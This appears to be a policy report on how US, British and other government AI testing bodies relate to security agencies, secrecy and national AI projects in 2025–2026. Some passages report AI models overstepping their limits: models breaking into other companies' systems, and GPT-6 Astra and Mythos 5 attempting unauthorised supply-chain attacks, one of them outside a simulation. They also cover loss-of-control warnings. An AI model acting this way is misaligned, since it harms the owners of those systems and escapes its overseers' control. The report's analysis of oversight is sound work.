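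In early August officials finished the testing scheme the June order called for, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. They discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that briefing, some of whom spoke to Nolan for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The scheme reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the scheme, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them.

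During the review, the government is to keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them. Nolan thought a reported line, "employees would be limited from accessing models", seemed to refer to the developer's own employees. If so, a company might have to stop using its new model for its own research for up to 30 days. That would restrain development, which the export controls hardly touched. But the line is ambiguous, the scheme is voluntary, and no outsider can check the wording.

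The scheme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These include China's strongest releases, and a lobbyist told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for those. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled Chinese companies to take part, but the exclusion means that the NSA will learn mainly about American companies from early access. To judge China's progress, officials still need tests like those the centre ran on DeepSeek and Kimi K3.

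Critics who usually disagree objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer rules, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill to put oversight under civilian control, did not want oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus".

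These objections did not change the policy. The scheme was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026). That month the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records under freedom-of-information law. But in early November the government declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protecting test questions doesn't explain why the public can't know which models the scheme covers or what the government may do with those models.

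The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models," and added that the agency would take advantage of it. He was talking about obtaining and using AI as well as testing it. "Access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one to test classified networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba didn't say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the early-access scheme was working yet. He said people would check that the agency's use of AI complied with surveillance law.

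His remark shows why the unpublished terms matter. Under the June order, access should be subject to requirements on "use", and the NSA both designates the models and hacks foreign networks. If the scheme limits the agency to testing, publishing that limit would reassure developers and foreign governments with little downside. Officials may have written such a limit, but outsiders cannot rely on it while it is unpublished.

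### Moving closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, which explains the centre's latest name. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration did not say how it would monitor them. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

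The Accord does not look much like militarisation, because it leaves much of the checking to companies and auditors they hire. Somebody independent will need to judge whether the audits are any good. The testing centre has the relevant experience and could do this if it has enough staff left.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report from The Information. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. A Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The same month,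 Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The article also mentions departures from the centre, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics feared that the White House would politicise decisions about cyber and biological risks.

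Others thought that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their view is reasonable. Although the centre was formally independent inside Commerce, the June order did not mention it and officials still halted its publications. A tester who can speak directly to the science adviser may do more good than one who publishes reports that nobody in power reads. The coordination problem was probably real too, since Treasury, Commerce and the National Cyber Director had all been handling AI at once.

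The weakness of this argument is that Cairncross, who had helped to stop the testers' publications, would be one of their new superiors. Officials who depend on his goodwill may find it harder to tell him something unwelcome, and the public would have no published results to compare with his decisions. Sending three senior officials to the White House also leaves a small centre with fewer people to run its tests. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross runs a military or intelligence agency, so the move itself does not put the testers under one. Clayton's appointment comes closer to doing that, because he oversees the intelligence agencies and now also coordinates AI policy.

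### Is there evidence of attack or acceleration?

The first two outcomes people call "capture", a narrower mission and secret findings, have both happened to some extent. The secrecy is clearer, because the centre has kept testing but stopped publishing. Its mission has narrowed only partly, since it still works on chemistry as well as hacking. Its greatest loss has been its place in the government's main process for new models.

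There is no comparable evidence that the centre's staff or tools are used for attacks. No public order, transfer or budget line gives its testers, tests or borrowed models to a unit that conducts operations. The lack of evidence would have been more reassuring in 2025, when the centre still published its evaluations and the main government tests were not classified.

The TRAINS taskforce is the most plausible route for a quiet transfer of expertise. People from other agencies may join the centre's evaluations, the NSA belongs to the taskforce, and developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. An NSA employee who helped draw out a model's hacking skills would return to the agency knowing how to do so. NIST does not say in its description of the agreements what visiting evaluators may do with that knowledge. This creates an opportunity for redirection, but no one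 has reported a case.

The NSA also needs that route less than it did. It has already been using versions of Mythos through its own arrangements with Anthropic, and the June order gives it a leading role in a separate early-access scheme. If it eventually uses pre-release models for attack, it could get them directly from the companies. Neither strict rules at the testing centre nor closing it would prevent that.

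Similarly, the evidence of acceleration is strong for the government but weak for the centre. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* reads, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The June memorandum sets deadlines for military and intelligence agencies in pursuit of that goal. But those agencies are to get their models from companies and their test methods from the NSA and its partners. No public evidence connects the centre's staff or tests to a national AGI project either.

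The events of 2026 offer little support for the idea that the centre's findings encouraged the race by alarming officials. The Center for American Progress traces the June order to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had dangerous hacking abilities, and a company executive's warning set off the export controls. Officials took both warnings seriously even though neither came from a government tester.

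## What has happened in Britain and other countries

Britain's AI Security Institute was already working with intelligence agencies and defence scientists when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It still publishes its findings, which the US testing centre no longer does, and some of them embarrass leading American companies or the institute itself. Most other countries' institutes have weaker ties to their security establishments, but they also do different work, so it is hard to tell what effect the ties have.

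### The renaming and the security partners

Ten days after promising that the institute's work "won't change", Peter Kyle went further, telling Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ officer who then ran the institute, saw more of a break. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit".

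Kyle's claim of continuity is accurate about the institute's partners, since the renaming publicised relationships that already existed. According to the UK government, the 2023 advisory board of the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, included the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security, as well as a practising family doctor. The institute was a founding partner of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings universities, companies and intelligence agencies together on cyber defence. Brian Sims listed it as a partner under its old name in Security Matters magazine, alongside GCHQ and the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl.

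Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that Dstl scientists work with the institute to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, a category that includes chemistry and biology. This is ordinary safety work, but Dstl also advises the armed forces and could use the results for other purposes.

The NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, contributes its knowledge of hackers. The Home Office works with a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. That team's work could also be redirected, but towards policing. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes the team's plan to work with AI developers and law enforcement to study criminal prompts in usage data. People might reasonably object to that on privacy grounds, but it has little to do with a race between states.

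Kyle did use some of the language of competition. He told Parliament that the democratic world should "maintain our leadership in AI", and that Britain would share the institute's research with its allies. A year later, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, described military AI as a separate project. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he said that a national security agenda would support Britain's "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities" and that the institute's work on risks complemented it, but he did not explain where the boundary between the two was.

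### What the institute has published since

The AI Security Institute published 72 blog posts between the renaming and 26 October 2026. The table groups them by main subject. "Loss of control" covers AI systems that escape human oversight, and "alignment" means trying to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Some posts fit more than one row, so the figures are approximate.

| Main subject | 2025, after the renaming | 2026, to 26 October |
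|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biology and crime | 2 | 11 |
| Safeguards against misuse or tampering | 5 | 2 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 7 | 10 |
| Effects on people and society | 4 | 4 |
| Testing methods and tools | 6 | 7 |
| Partnerships, plans and general news | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **31** | **41** |

About a quarter of the posts are on loss of control and alignment, more than on any other subject. Kyle had told the science committee that risks from "the models themselves" would stay within the institute's scope, and they have. Another 18% of the posts are on misuse and 10% are on safeguards.

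The growth in misuse posts came almost entirely from hacking, which was the main subject of nine posts in 2026 and of none in 2025 after the renaming. The timing fits the progress of the models better than it fits a military turn, though someone who suspects such a turn could cite the increase. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks the models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Any organization that studied dangerous AI would have written more about hacking in the year that Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network.

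The institute also kept studying some subjects with no obvious military use, including whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter their users, and admit to being AI when asked. Its experiments on political persuasion involved more than 76,000 people. The institute has no post devoted to bias, as Kyle intended, but it had none before the renaming either.

A count of posts is limited evidence because it gives a short announcement the same weight as a year of research and leaves out classified work.

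The institute still names the models it tests. In 2026 it published cyber results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the US testing centre. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models did. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack outside a simulation, during one of the institute's own tests. Officials who wanted to protect allied companies, or their own reputation, would probably not have published these findings.

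Some of the published results are also useful for following a race. In July 2026 the institute compared open-weight models with the best closed ones and found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison helps defenders estimate how soon criminals will have today's best hacking tools, but American officials can also use it to track how fast their country's lead is shrinking.

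The institute is most secretive about chemistry and biology. Its research agenda says that it cannot publish all of its methods and objectives, and omits its work on dual-use science. Since the renaming, it has published only two posts about AI for biology, both on 26 October 2026, and the table counts one of them under safeguards. This is also the subject it works on with Dstl, but a civilian body with no defence partner would have the same reason to keep such tests secret.

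### Is there any defence tasking?

No public order, contract or budget line assigns the institute work for military operations. Its visible work with the NCSC is protective. The two have published advice on using frontier AI for cyber defence and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), are working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

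But security agencies do receive what the institute learns. In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) said that the institute works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners to share information about AI capabilities. Beaumont recorded several exercises and briefings with national security partners in 2025. The research agenda lists informing government decisions first among the institute's three ways of having an effect and names national security partners among the main recipients.

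In the same agenda, the institute planned to train AI agents further until they beat the best existing performance at cyber tasks, to find the limit of what models can do. This is a sound way to avoid underestimating an attacker, but it also produces a better hacking agent, or at least the knowledge of how to make one. Either would be useful to an offensive unit. GCHQ breaks into foreign networks as well as defending British ones, and the public would be unlikely to hear if it used the method.

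### Staff, money and a new home

The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By July 2026, when the science and technology department published its annual report (DSIT, 2026), the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 models, and had signed access agreements with the main developers.

Ministers set aside £240 million for the institute in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of a £2 billion allocation for AI, which covers 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Spread evenly over those four years, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year, many times what the US testing centre receives.

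Eight days after the department published its annual report, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that month, divided its functions among other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* says that AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI moved there too. The Cabinet Office has long housed the National Security Secretariat, so the testers are now closer to the officials who coordinate security policy. They also share a department with colleagues whose job is to get AI into use quickly, as they did before the move.

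The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office resembles the American plan to bring testing officials into the White House. The institute still released its findings on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 after the move, so working near the head of government doesn't by itself stop testers from publishing.

By September 2026 the institute also had a new director, Henry de Zoete, who had advised former prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI. A government that wanted the intelligence agencies to have closer control of the institute would probably not have replaced a former GCHQ officer with a political adviser.

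Parliament has had more trouble getting a meeting with the institute. The Commons business committee asked for one in July 2026 and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," the committee's chairman complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). Disorganisation is a more likely explanation than secrecy, because the committee wanted evidence on AI and the future of work, and the institute was changing departments at the time. But MPs who struggle to arrange a meeting would find it even harder to discover how the institute's work is used in secret.

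### Seventeen days without new American models

The institute's most serious setback in 2026 came in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

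The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called the reversal a softer stance on international safety work. The next day Narayan, by then AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could change this. Its access depends on the goodwill of companies, most of them American, and the American government can evidently influence that goodwill. Years of cooperation with American security agencies did not prevent the interruption.

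The official reason was defensive. A model that is good at hacking may expose weaknesses in American networks, and officials wanted to find those weaknesses first. Still, they treated a close ally's safety testers as a possible source of leaks. An administration more concerned with the models' safety would have wanted a second team, larger than its own, to examine them as early as possible.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised the institute to rely less on early access, help build a British industry of private AI testers, and invest in verification, meaning ways to check claims about how a company or country has built and tested its AI. They thought the institute could act as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. The government had already promised in October to support verification, without giving details. If it follows through, British testers would be developing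 what a state needs to check that a rival is complying with an agreement, which would also redirect their expertise, but away from a race.

The AI Security Institute has already begun to go beyond testing. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers how developers should manage risks that now appear while they are still building a model. The paper draws on work with the US testing centre, and the institute says it is not trying to impose requirements on companies.

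A month later the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Downing Street published on 30 November. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

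Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. He said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter shows that a body with long-standing ties to GCHQ could still publicly warn its government about a danger with no obvious military use.

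### Bodies with weaker defence ties

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has no army or spy agency. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike Britain's institute, the Office can demand information and access to a model under the Act, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules.

These differences have not made the Office more open about particular models. Under its voluntary code of practice, the developers of the most capable models send it detailed safety reports but have to publish only summaries, and only when the risks make it necessary. The full reports may contain trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. So even a regulator with no defence partner can hold a lot of information that the public never sees.

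Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and has published general guides to safety evaluation and to testing by simulated attack. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University and has led joint tests of how models behave in different languages. Both have less reason for secrecy than Britain's institute because a guide to running a fair test, or a finding that a model responds less safely in Malay than in English, is of little use to an attacker.

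China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new government laboratory. Chinese researchers publish some tests of dangerous capabilities. But China has a long-standing policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian institutions to share technology with the armed forces, and outsiders know little about whether safety research is shared in this way. American or British officials who fear the worst will assume that it is. Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion about British research from the British institute's published list of partners.

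### The international network

The international network that links the institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member. The members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

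The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done. It also suits the more modest purpose of agreeing on how to run a test properly, which countries can do even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or who should lead in it. The members have tested AI agents together for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber threats. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and released NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing of language models.

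The Americans have been open about pursuing national advantage in the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for sound measurement. It also noted that the members' early consensus resembled the centre's own draft guidance. If other countries adopt American testing methods, American companies will find it easier to sell to them. That is commercial competition rather than a national-security race, and shared methods also make it easier for members to trust one another's results.

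None of this work limits what any member may build. The network has survived the US government's change in attitude by keeping to subjects its members have little reason to dispute.

### Do security ties lead to secrecy?

The American and British bodies have the closest known ties to security agencies. In June 2026, officials stopped the US testing centre from publishing. The British institute published at least 15 posts in the months that followed, including critical findings about named American models. Security ties alone therefore don't produce secrecy. The officials who stopped the US centre from publishing were setting up a new, partly classified testing scheme, and Britain has no equivalent.

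An institute's secrecy seems to depend more on what it tests than on whether it has security partners. Britain's institute is open about its work on hacking and loss of control but says little about chemical and biological weapons. Japan's and Singapore's institutes concentrate on subjects that need little secrecy. Even if a larger survey found that institutes with security partners were more secretive, the partners might not be the reason, because governments tend to bring in security agencies to test AI for weapons risks.

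The ties matter more for who receives the findings. British ministers and the institute say that security agencies get information about what models can do, and nobody has described a rule that limits those agencies to defensive uses. GCHQ could therefore use the institute's work for attack, though there is no public evidence that it has.

There are too few cases to settle much, and they are not independent of one another. The American and British bodies have tested models together since 2024, and a request from the White House interrupted Britain's supply of new models. Britain's record of openness is also short, and no law requires the institute to publish. A minister could stop it from publishing as quickly as American officials stopped the testing centre.

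## Have public computers and laboratories been drawn into a national AI project?

In November 2024 an official US commission asked Congress for a national AGI project. Congress has not created one, but the government has since expanded its use of AI at the national laboratories, including the three that look after nuclear weapons. Many of the national laboratories also help test AI models for danger. If safety expertise were to end up in a state-led AGI project, the laboratories would be a likely place for that to happen.

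### What the Commission asked for

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. All 12 members approved the report, which defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but also said it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", a much higher standard.

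As practical steps, the Commission proposed that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that moves government orders ahead of other customers'. Neither step involved public supercomputers, national laboratories or government testers.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. So in the best-known proposal for a national AGI project, the government would mainly provide money and priority, and its own AI capacity was not the starting point.

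When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. This is close to Karnofsky's fear that listeners would accept that AI will be powerful and conclude that the right country must get it first. Kuiken also thought the United States should assume that China's progress would surprise it, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. An official who reasons this way would race without an alarming test result, and probably even after a reassuring one.

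In a defence law of December 2025, Congress settled for something much smaller, telling the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee has to meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe its job as making Pentagon policy on how to evaluate and govern advanced AI, including AGI, and reduce its risks. The committee also studies what adversaries are doing. It might one day recommend a national project, and testers' findings would be obvious evidence for it to use, but it has no mandate to build AGI.

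The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's later reports drew attention for other ideas. Breaking Defense (2025) covered its calls for a quantum technology initiative and for a rule requiring American companies to rent their advanced chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them. By the time of the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), Kuiken was vice chair and Randall Schriver, who had joined him in defending the AGI proposal to Axios, was chair.

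Their proposal also assumed a race that the Chinese state may not be in. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to put AI to use rather than to achieve AGI, though some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI.

### Who may use the public machines

Britain's AI Research Resource is a pool of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips. In January 2025, ministers promised to expand the pool at least twentyfold by 2030. Researchers can apply for time on the pool's machines. The AI Security Institute has priority but doesn't own them.

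Britain is already using public computers to build up a national AI industry, and has said so openly. It has opened Isambard-AI to companies backed by its Sovereign AI fund. This didn't require ministers to take anything from the testers. If computing time became scarce, the testers might have to compete with those companies for it, which would be a more ordinary problem than a secret AGI project.

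The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. It gives academics and teachers time on government machines and computing donated by companies, mainly for those who can't afford their own. The government could reassign some of this capacity, but it is spread across many sites and small grants, which would make it a poor starting point for training a frontier model.

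The Energy Department has much larger computers and a long history of secret work. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, described plans in July for two new Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). The cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos are also to run AI for American spies in data centres approved for classified work, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). An agency with these options has little reason to want a testing institute's computers.

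### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the American programme that looks most like a national AI project. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance". McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials compared the programme to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

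The Genesis Mission's stated purpose is to double the productivity and impact of American science. The energy secretary is to connect the national laboratories' computers and data in a "closed-loop" platform, according to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the system uses the results to help choose the next one.

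In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects for the Genesis Mission from more than 5,000 applications. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House put federal commitments to the mission at more than $5 billion. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. By October the first-year total had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" here is only the administration's new name for AI.

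So far, Genesis is a project to build AI tools for science, not a national AGI project. The order calls for training AI models on federal scientific data and building AI agents that help with research. Companies of the kind the Commission wanted to pay lead only about 7% of the first projects. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

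Burt lists faster design of weapons systems among the mission's official challenges, along with early detection of biological threats and laboratories that AI can run by itself. The mission therefore uses public computers and laboratories to seek military advantage. Some of these laboratories have designed weapons since the 1940s, so this is hardly a redirection of safety testing.

At least nine national laboratories belong to both the US testing centre's TRAINS taskforce and the Genesis consortium. Ten were founding members of the taskforce, and the consortium includes 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. A scientist who tests a model for the taskforce may work at the same site as colleagues who use AI to design weapons, and could advise them without any formal transfer, though nobody has reported that this has happened.

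A future president could also give Genesis a new purpose. The project already has money, secure sites and a department in charge, which would save time. It lacks a team that has trained a frontier model, and the companies that employ such teams have made only small commitments to it. Microsoft's contribution is $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million is for engineering and other support. Burt calls this "a mere drop in the bucket".

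The comparison with the Manhattan Project may do harm even if Genesis never builds AGI. Huxiu's headline calls the mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age, although the article explains that the aim isn't to train a bigger chatbot. A Chinese official who reads about a race for dominance, classified computers and weapons design could reasonably suspect that the mission goes beyond what the Energy Department has announced.

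### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of safety testing followed by national-security use. In July 2024, the laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of how much GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, could help people do practical biology.

In earlier tests, GPT-4 gave people a "mild uplift" in finding information that could contribute to a biological threat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). Those tests used only written tasks, and listing the steps of a procedure is much easier than carrying it out with real samples. In the new study, experts and novices would work in a laboratory on harmless tasks, such as growing cells, separating them in a centrifuge and inserting foreign genes, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They could show GPT-4o their equipment through a camera and ask it questions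 aloud. The researchers would measure how much its help improved the participants' work.

OpenAI (2024) linked the study to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which he asked the Energy Department's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models. The study was a typical dangerous-capability evaluation, and nothing in either partner's announcement suggests a plan to use the results for weapons.

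In January 2025 the partners announced a very different agreement, under which OpenAI would install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. By August, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it was for national-security science, including research on how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called the partnership an important step towards keeping America's "competitive advantage in AI".

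Both partners connected the two agreements. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI says that the Venado partnership "builds on our successful earlier collaboration" on bioweapons risk. In its January announcement, the laboratory also mentioned its work with OpenAI on safety and on assessing the o1 model's reasoning.

The Venado deal might well have happened without the biology study. Los Alamos says it always planned to move the machine to a secure network. By January 2025 the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including the design of new materials, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Livermore and Sandia also got access to Venado, although neither was a partner in the biology study. A measurement of how well novices grow cells would be of little use in plutonium research.

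The study therefore probably made the deal easier but did not cause it. Each side had learned how the other worked and whom to call, and OpenAI could point to a record of careful work with a weapons laboratory. A safety test can help bring a company and a security agency together even if its results are not passed on.

Safety experts kept a role in the new agreement. OpenAI said support for nuclear-security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. People who worry about AI in nuclear weapons work may welcome that advice, think it helped make the deal acceptable, or both.

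The agreement was also far from a national AGI project. Los Alamos was running a model that OpenAI had already trained, which takes much less computing and expertise than training one. But the government could now use the model on its own classified machine.

Agencies can get what they want from AI companies without a safety study first. Documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

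### How much the testers could add

The British institute is the best-funded government tester whose figures are public, so it gives a high estimate of what evaluators could bring to a national project. The table compares it with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has grown since then, so the gaps are probably wider now.

| | AI Security Institute | OpenAI in 2025 | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 100 technical staff | More than 3,000 employees | About 30 times |
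| Money per year | About £60 million, or $80 million | About $13.4 billion on research and development | About 170 times |
| AI processors | Priority use of a shared pool whose largest machine has 5,448 | More than 1 million | More than 180 times |

OpenAI's staff figure comes from an account by a former engineer. The spending figure is double the $6.7 billion that The Information reported for the first half of the year. The processor figure is the number that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in July 2025 he expected to have running by the end of the year. Processors differ in power, so that row is only a rough guide. The US testing centre's $10 million a year is a sixth of the Microsoft sum described as a "drop in the bucket".

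Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a very large run at the time. By a rough calculation, Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half to do that many operations, and Venado about three years, with each machine doing nothing else. A Grace Hopper superchip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the whole of Isambard-AI would manage about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second.

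A model that needed a tenth as much computing would take Isambard-AI less than two months. The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a government with very good researchers could do more with its machines than the first calculation suggests. But it would need those researchers, as well as computing for the many experiments that come before a successful training run. A state serious about building AGI would do what the Commission proposed and pay the companies that already have the researchers and the computing.

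The testers come closest to matching the companies in number of staff. The gap is even smaller than the table shows, because OpenAI's 3,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers. Still, a hundred good engineers would be a modest addition to a national project that could hire from several companies.

The testers' knowledge of the companies' models would be harder to replace. An engineer at OpenAI knows OpenAI's unreleased models but normally can't use a competitor's with the safeguards off. A government tester may have examined models from all the leading companies under similar conditions, and knows which models do best at which tasks. That knowledge would be extremely useful to officials deciding quickly which companies to bring into a national project. Testers also know the companies' technical staff, and many testers already work with classified material, while a newcomer may wait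 months for a security clearance.

These advantages would mostly help a project in its first few months. Testers could help officials choose companies, draft technical requirements and tell when a contractor was exaggerating. They generally don't learn how a company trained its model, so they couldn't pass on the method even if the government ordered them to. An institute could therefore plausibly help a national project start a little sooner, but it's much less likely to determine whether the project succeeds.

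### Safety experts inside a national project

Testers might affect when such a project stops more than how fast it goes. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make AGI development less dangerous if the US government took direct control of it. She takes no position on whether it should. Her plan draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and much of it depends on people who know how to test models.

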